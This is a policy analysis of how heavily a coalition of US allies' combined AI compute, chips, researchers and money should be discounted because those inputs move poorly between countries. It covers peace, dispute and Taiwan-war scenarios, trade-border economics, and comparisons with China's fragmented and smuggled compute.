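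Many of the best open models come from China. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. Allied armed forces would be reluctant to rely on a Chinese model, even one running on their own servers, because they can't rule out hidden flaws. Future releases are also uncertain. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes China and the United States as both tightening control over frontier models. If releases stopped, an ally could keep the copies it had, but they would fall further behind newer models every month.

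Downloaded weights also need computers to run on. An ally that normally gets 80% of its AI computing from abroad would have a fifth of its usual capacity after a complete cut-off, however many open models it had stored. Essential services could keep running, but most businesses would have to wait. The location of chips is therefore very important for this fallback, even if it matters little on an ordinary day.

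Leicht suggests that European allies could share one fallback developer, such as Mistral, and that this would also give the developer enough customers to survive. He warns against forcing companies to use a weaker domestic model in normal times, because they would lose business to competitors with better ones. A shared fallback would cost far less than having each ally try to reach the frontier.

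### Which purposes services can serve

For most commercial work, renting a model is a good substitute for having the inputs. Several companies sell similar models, prices have been falling, and a business that loses one supplier can usually switch to another within days if it has prepared. An insurer in Madrid, for example, gains almost nothing from Spanish chips. The main exceptions are businesses where a slightly better model decides who wins, as in some financial trading, and those where an interruption of a few days endangers people.

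Defence is different because originator control may keep the relevant data from leaving the country, and a ban during a crisis could do more harm in a day than the June order did in 18 days. The developer may also object to the use, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons. In cyber defence, the newest version matters because attackers may soon have something similar, so ENISA's wait until September probably did more harm than the loss of Fable 5. European members of NATO were both demanding access to Mythos and building their own defence AI, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

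These problems are smaller if the question is what the coalition can do together. If the United States fought alongside Japan against China, Washington would have every reason to let Japanese forces use American models. Japan's own inputs would matter most if the two governments disagreed, or if demand for American models were so high that Japanese requests had to wait.

Rented services also give an ally no bargaining power. The American government cut off a model within hours. The Netherlands could respond by withholding lithography machines, but American users might not feel a chip shortage for months, and Dutch companies would lose sales in the meantime. AI Frontiers argues that allies should host more of the American labs' data centres, because the labs would then have more to lose from a ban. This would help, but the government issued the June order even though it also cut Anthropic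 off from its American customers for two weeks or more.

AI services are least able to substitute for inputs when an ally wants to build frontier models itself. Rented models can write code and suggest experiments, but they don't supply the compute to run those experiments at scale. The ally still has to bring together chips, sites with electricity and experienced researchers in places where it can use them.

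## How much should a coalition total be discounted?

An ally that wants to build a frontier model needs inputs that move at very different speeds. This table ranks them from the most to the least mobile between allies:

| Input | How far it moves | How fast | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text and other public data | Anywhere | Minutes | Copyright owners, in some countries |
| Private capital | Almost anywhere | Days, or months if a government screens the deal | Governments, mainly for controlling stakes |
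| Advanced chips | Among most close allies without a licence | Days to ship, often much longer to get an order filled | The US Commerce Department and the sellers |
| Researchers and engineers | Anywhere in principle, but few move | Weeks to 18 months | The host government and the researchers themselves |
| Public money | Rarely beyond the country that raised it | Years | Governments and legislatures |
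| Chip factories and know-how | To a few subsidised sites | Three to five years | The company, its home government and its machine suppliers |
| Military and classified data | Within small groups such as AUKUS | As long as negotiations take | Every agency that supplied a document |
| Sites with electricity | Not at all | Two to three and a half years to build another | Local authorities and grid operators |

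Finished AI services would rank near the top because they cross a border in a second, although the US government stopped two of them within hours in June 2026.

An input with a low rank isn't always a problem. Electricity is hard to move, for example, but allies can send chips to the sites that have it. Manufacturing know-how and military data are harder to work around, because they have no substitutes and their owners have strong reasons not to share them.

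### The largest possible discount

No accepted discount rate for coalition totals exists, and there have been too few joint AI projects to estimate one from experience. But simple arithmetic can show how large the discount could be. Let U be the American quantity of an input, A the quantity in all other members, and s the share of A that the coalition can actually use. Then

discount = (1 − s) × A / (U + A)

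The discount ranges from zero, when the coalition can use everything (s = 1), to a maximum of A / (U + A), when it can use nothing outside the United States (s = 0).

For compute, the United States has 72% of the world total, China 10% and all other countries 18%. An analyst who ignored every chip in those other countries would cut the non-Chinese total by

18 / (72 + 18) = 20%

So the discount for compute is at most a fifth. It must be lower for any real alliance, because the 18% includes many countries outside it. According to a chart by Abecassis and colleagues, in October 2025 the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China had 231,000 and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 together. On those figures, ignoring the six would discount a G7 coalition's total by about 7%.

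However, the chart covers only a small part of the world's compute. Epoch AI's research on smuggling implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, some 16 times the chart's total. The Federal Reserve (2026) also treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data on AI clusters as lower bounds, partly because China discloses little about its computing. The 20% limit is safer because it comes from customs and production data with wider coverage.

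The same calculation gives very different limits for other inputs:

| Input | United States | All others except China | Largest possible discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment received, 2025 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| AI compute, by location | 72% | 18% | 20% |
| Top AI researchers, 2025 | 34% | 25% | 42% |
| Production of chips of all kinds | about 10% | 65% to 70% | about 87% |
| Assembly of the most advanced lithography machines | none | 100% | 100% |

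The chip production row is based on the assumption that China makes between a fifth and a quarter of the world's chips. High-bandwidth memory would be near the bottom of the table, because even Micron, an American company, makes most of its memory for AI chips in Asia.

A single discount rate for all inputs is therefore wrong. The average of the five limits is 53%, which is far too high for compute and far too low for lithography. The last row also shows that the United States and the Netherlands depend on each other. ASML's machines use a light source from San Diego, so if the two countries stopped trading, neither could build a working machine.

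These limits treat an unavailable input as worthless. In normal times that is much too harsh, because a researcher in Seoul who never moves to California still does research in Seoul. The two-country model gives a better idea of what the coalition loses when inputs simply stay at home. Suppose the United States is one country, with 72 units of compute and 34.2 of talent, and everyone else outside China is the other, with 18 and 25.2. Under the square-root rule, they produce

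√(72 × 34.2) + √(18 × 25.2) ≈ 49.6 + 21.3 = 70.9

apart, and

√(90 × 59.4) ≈ 73.1

together. The integration loss is only 3%. If the scarcer input alone sets output, the loss can reach 22%.

The loss is larger if the coalition needs a single project to be as capable as possible. The American project alone would fall short of a fully pooled one by 32% under the square-root rule, and by up to 42% if the scarcer input determines output. All of these loss estimates are too high if the ranking of researchers undercounts American companies, as seems likely.

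### Peace, a dispute and a war

The right discount also depends on how well the allies are getting along, and on whether their suppliers are safe:

| Input | Normal trade | Dispute between the United States and its allies | War over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips already installed | Close to zero for most work | 20% for the United States, 80% for the allies | Small, if the fighting spares the data centres |
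| New AI chips | Close to zero | Up to 100% for the allies, and eventually for the United States | Nearly 100% |
| Researchers | 3% to 22% of joint output, if nobody moves | 42% for the United States, 58% for the allies | Little direct change |

The figures for a dispute assume a complete break, so they are upper limits on the losses, not forecasts. A single total is useless in a dispute because it doesn't show how much each side would lose. The United States would lose access to a fifth of the coalition's compute, and its allies would lose access to four fifths.

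The allies' best hope of restoring the balance is to threaten the American supply of chips. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) calls this a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped selling chips to an allied AI project, the allies would restrict lithography machines, raw materials and perhaps memory. Nvidia needs these inputs to stay in business, so Leicht expects it to lobby for continued sales. He thinks such threats normally achieve little but could work if many allies made them together to back one modest demand.

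If the Netherlands carried out the threat by cutting off chipmaking machines to Arizona alone, most American AI chips would still come from Taiwan. If it also cut off Taiwan, it would hurt itself and every ally that buys chips there. The threat is therefore more useful than the cutoff itself. To make such a threat, governments also have to know what they could withhold. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with countries' actual positions in the AI supply chain, and found that the documents concentrate on familiar end products such as language models and miss materials, packaging and networking hardware.

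In a war over Taiwan, the allies would be on the same side but would have very few new chips to share. If the world's AI compute would otherwise double every year, a complete halt in chip deliveries would leave the coalition with half its expected compute after one year and a quarter after two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that a conflict would threaten the American AI industry, and suggests that Washington use the industry's dependence on Taiwan to persuade American companies and Beijing that Taiwan's stability is good for business.

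RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that once chip supplies stop, there are generally no good responses, because nobody invested in enough alternative capacity beforehand. It reaches the same conclusion for a peaceful unification of Taiwan with China. In that case the factories might keep running, but under Beijing's authority, so the coalition's total would shrink and China's would grow. China might gain less than the coalition lost, since the allies could withhold machines and spare parts.

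The wider economic damage would be uneven. In estimates published by Insurance Journal (2026), the first year of a war would shrink the economy by 6.6% in the United States, 6.1% in Britain, 10.9% in the EU, 14.7% in Japan and 23% in South Korea, against 11% in China. Weighted by economic size, the five allied figures average about 9%. The coalition's economy would therefore shrink slightly less than China's, but the largest percentage loss would be in South Korea, which makes most of the memory for AI chips.

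The allies could still reduce the danger. The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers American self-sufficiency in chips unrealistic, and recommends stockpiling minerals, diversifying sources and approving second suppliers before anyone needs them. These measures address China's hold over materials more than the loss of Taiwan's factories. Maremonti's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* describes Europe and Taiwan as natural partners, with Europe strong in equipment and Taiwan in advanced manufacturing, but they have largely neglected joint crisis planning.

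It is better to give a separate discount for each scenario than a single average weighted by probability. With a 2% chance of war in a given year and a wartime discount of nearly 100% on new chips, the expected discount is about 2%. That figure is misleading because the coalition would lose nothing in almost every year, but nearly all its new supply in a year with a war.

### What borders cost elsewhere

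Economists have spent decades measuring how much borders between friendly countries reduce trade. The best-known study, John McCallum's *National Borders Matter* (1995), used Canadian trade data from 1988 and found that a Canadian province traded about 22 times as much with another province as with an American state of the same size and at the same distance. The result surprised many economists because the two countries had few tariffs and mostly shared a language.

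In *Gravity with Gravitas* (2003), James Anderson and Eric van Wincoop showed that the factor of 22 exaggerates the effect, because Canada's economy is so small. A simplified example explains why. Suppose a small country has two regions, a large one has 100, and every region sells one unit of goods to each of the 102 regions, including itself. A new border barrier then cuts trade between the countries by 20%. Each region in the small country sells 80 units abroad instead of 100, and has 22 left to sell at home, or 11 to each region. It now sells almost 14 times as much to its neighbour as to a foreign region:

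11 / 0.8 = 13.75

A barrier that reduces trade by only a fifth can therefore look enormous in this kind of comparison. Anderson and van Wincoop corrected for this and estimated that the border reduced trade between the United States and Canada by 44%, and that borders between industrialised countries generally reduce trade by 20% to 50%.

Judgements about AI coalitions can go wrong in the same way. A small ally may look almost completely cut off because most of what it needs is abroad, while the coalition as a whole loses little. Both can be true, but the discount on the coalition's total should reflect only the coalition's loss.

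A 44% fall in trade is also much less serious than a 44% fall in income. In a formula that several standard trade models share, a country's real income is proportional to

(share of spending on domestic goods)^(−1/ε)

where ε is the percentage by which imports fall when trade costs rise by 1%. Suppose a country would spend 30% of its income on imports if there were no border, and the border cuts this to 17%. Its domestic share then rises from 70% to 83%. With an ε of 5, its income falls by

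1 − (0.70 / 0.83)^(1/5) ≈ 3%

The formula assumes that a country can replace missing imports with something similar made at home. That is reasonable for furniture, and partly for AI models, but not for ASML's machines. The benchmark therefore supports a small discount for inputs with substitutes but provides almost no information about the supply of chips.

Even a union with free movement and a common market keeps large trade barriers. In its October 2024 outlook for Europe, the IMF estimated that barriers between EU members were equivalent to an average tariff of about 44% on manufactured goods and 110% on services, compared with 15% for goods traded between American states. The IMF inferred these numbers from how much less countries trade with each other than a model predicts, so they include the effects of language, habit and taste as well as regulation. Governments could remove only some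 of these barriers. A looser coalition of allies would probably face higher barriers than the EU, although an AI model that works in many languages might avoid some of them.

For public spending on AI, European defence is a closer comparison, because governments there also prefer to buy from their own companies. In 2017 the European Commission counted 178 types of major weapon system in the EU and 30 in the United States. It estimated that not cooperating cost between €25 billion and €100 billion a year, and that joint procurement could save up to 30% of defence spending. If duplication wasted 30% of the EU's €30 billion gigafactory programme, the loss would be about €9 billion. These figures are rough, as the Commission's highest cost estimate is four times its lowest, and its weapons count includes old systems that armies bought long ago.

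### A frontier project without the United States

The Oxford blueprint for a joint project by mid-sized economies depends on pooling, and its main economic argument is sound. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Training a model costs the same however many countries share it, so ten countries that each train their own pay that cost ten times. Abecassis and colleagues want the countries to share this fixed cost, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents.

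One paper projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. It counts at least €20 billion in EU commitments, which is close to the cluster's cost, so the project looks affordable.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates a far higher cost of roughly $500 billion over four years. This includes $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centres, $65 billion for staff, $25 billion to buy existing AI companies, $25 billion to rent computers until the project has its own, $13 billion for electricity and grid improvements, and $3 billion for foreign AI agents. It also includes $80 billion for subsidies and payments to limit political opposition, which he calls bribes. He warns that some of his numbers could be off by a lot.

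The two estimates differ mainly because the Oxford figures cover one training run or one cluster, while Leicht's includes years of experiments, computing for AI agents that help with research, and everything else a laboratory needs to stay at the frontier. Actual spending suggests that the scale of Leicht's estimate is more realistic. The Oxford blueprint's leading cluster of 2028 would cost less than 17 months of computing at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI. Abecassis and colleagues do say that the project would probably need significantly more investment to keep up, and that it would not have to match American spending if it used new methods and concentrated on fewer goals.

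Their evidence is that DeepSeek and Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less money. Leicht objects that the low cost figures quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the research behind it. He also doubts that a government project would find a better method before the American labs, which have more researchers and more chips.

Leicht thinks the project would need about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Each has roughly the computing power of two and a half H100s, so the total is about 7.5 million H100-equivalents. That is almost as much as all the AI compute outside the United States and China in mid-2026, and people are already using those chips. Nearly all of the project's compute would have to be new, so the existing coalition total is little help in judging whether the project is possible.

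Following the blueprint's advice to use as little foreign-owned computing as possible, even inside member countries, would shrink the total further. Foreign companies run at least 21 of the EU's 27 cloud regions with AI chips, so a project that followed this advice strictly would give up more than three quarters of them.

The total should also be discounted because some countries may not join and others may leave. Leicht thinks South Korea, Japan and Britain probably can't be relied on to join, because they depend on the United States for security. That leaves the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely founders, so the coalition would lack Korean memory chips and Britain, the home of Google DeepMind. Washington could also offer any member large data centres and relaxed export rules in return for leaving. To discourage this, Leicht would have members irrevocably hand over most of their money,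 staff and infrastructure at the start.

The EU, Canada and Australia could afford the $500 billion, which spread over four years is about 0.5% of their combined output each year. Chips are a bigger obstacle, because the US Commerce Department could start requiring licences for them as soon as the project looked likely to succeed. Leicht considers his own plan politically unrealistic, and says readers can take it either as a proposal or as proof that the idea is hopeless.

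Leicht also rejects cheaper versions. He argues that if the United States locks up its best models, a model that is months behind will not protect an ally, and if those models stay available, the ally can buy American services. This leaves out short or partial interruptions like the one in June. His idea of a shared fallback developer would be enough for most users in those cases. His argument is convincing for military uses that need the very best model, but too stark for most others.

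On this evidence, the blueprint is right that mid-sized economies would do better together than apart, but it greatly overstates how much of what a frontier project needs they already have. Its compute total should be discounted heavily, and its talent total considerably, because few of the 87 researchers it counts are likely to move.

### A project led by the United States

Many of these obstacles disappear if the United States takes part. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies to train frontier models. It would start with a pilot, increase investment gradually based on the results, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. Members would get access to advanced chips. Belfield argues that the partnership could be safer, more secure and more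 legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or single countries.

Cost is a central reason for the proposal. Belfield expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. He admits that his case would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on ever more compute, or if methods for training across distant sites improved greatly. The second condition is partly coming true, at least for small models.

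The project would have no trouble with American chip licences, and Washington would have no reason to lure its members away. But Washington would also have less reason to share control. Adding every country outside China would increase American compute by at most 25%, though it could increase the number of top researchers by as much as 74%. Allies also offer memory chips, lithography machines and sites with electricity. Most of this already reaches American companies through ordinary trade, however, so the allies would be offering a promise that it will continue.

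Political conditions have changed since Belfield wrote in September 2024, when the United States and its partners were setting up a network of government institutes to test AI safety. In June 2026, the American government cut its allies off from a frontier model without warning. Leicht argues that neither economic interests nor mutual dependence reliably restrains such a government. If he is right, an ally has little reason to rely on an American promise of access that it can't enforce. An agreement that put some of the computers and a copy of the model's weights in allied countries would be more dependable, though American security officials would dislike it.

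Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) makes a different case for a coalition. It argues that China combines a protected home market with vast production capacity, at a scale the United States can't match alone. The United States is far ahead on its own in compute, but Rhodium Group considers the whole range of AI technology, including sensors, devices and networks, and how many customers the companies that make it can reach. It wants allies to agree on standards for trusted networks, which would give their companies a large market without China.

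Pooling customers is much easier than pooling inputs. A Finnish maker of network equipment can sell to Japan under a common standard without moving its factory, its engineers or its data. A coalition's customer total therefore needs a smaller discount than its chip factory total, as long as governments don't insist on buying from domestic suppliers.

### China's own divisions

China is one country, but its AI inputs aren't fully fungible either. Huawei, Cambricon and Moore Threads make competing chips, each with its own software, and engineers usually have to rework a program written for Nvidia chips before it runs well on any of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. A company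 with 10,000 Nvidia chips and 10,000 Huawei chips may therefore be unable to use them as 20,000 chips for one training run.

Domestic production is also small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the computing power Huawei will make in 2026 at about 1/25 of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks the ratio could reach about 100 to one by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Plentiful electricity helps China less than one might expect. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China, with up to 286 megawatts for AI computing. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and forecasts that it will stay far behind until at least 2028. If only the largest project counts, China is further behind than its 10%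 share of the world's compute suggests.

Chinese provinces duplicate each other's work much as European governments do. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Reuters reported the same month that many new data centres were running at 20% to 30% of capacity, often because local governments had built them far from customers or with unsuitable chips. Beijing was planning a national network to sell the unused computing power. Demand for AI has grown a lot since then, so fewer of these centres may be underused now.

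Beijing also holds back chips that its companies want. Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) summarizes Reuters' reporting that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November because China had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the stockpile contained almost as much computing power as smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

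Smuggled chips make China's total uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the quantity smuggled in two ways. One started from indictments and press reports about chips that disappeared on their way to legitimate buyers, and gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The other multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, and gave 700,000. The combined median was 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that reporters and prosecutors find between 10% and 80% of it.

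China had also bought or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally. Including the smuggled chips, it held roughly 7% to 12% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips work as well as legal ones, so their performance needs no discount. But many sellers moved only dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, and chips scattered among many buyers are of little use for a large training run.

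Chinese companies also rent computing abroad. ServerNews (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An analyst should subtract the rented chips in allied countries from the coalition's total and add them to China's while the contracts last. The forecast dates from October 2026, before the November rule restricted such rentals, so it is probably too high.

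Discounts on both sides partly cancel out. By location, the non-Chinese world has nine times as much compute as China. Ignoring everything outside the United States lowers this ratio to 7.2. If China could use only four fifths of its own compute, the ratio would be back at nine:

72 / (10 × 0.8) = 9

Incompatible chips and idle data centres could plausibly waste a fifth of China's computing, although no study has measured the loss. Unlike a coalition, China has a single government that could order companies to combine their chips in an emergency. The American government might be able to do the same with the chips on its territory, but no government could do it for the whole coalition.

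China also depends on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI traced chips through the Chinese and US economies using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. It estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States. The estimate covers the whole economy, including the chips in cars and washing machines, so it doesn't measure lost AI output. It also compares China only with the United States, the safest large member of the coalition. In the estimates for a war over Taiwan, the EU's economy shrinks by almost the same percentage as China's, and South Korea's by more than twice as much.
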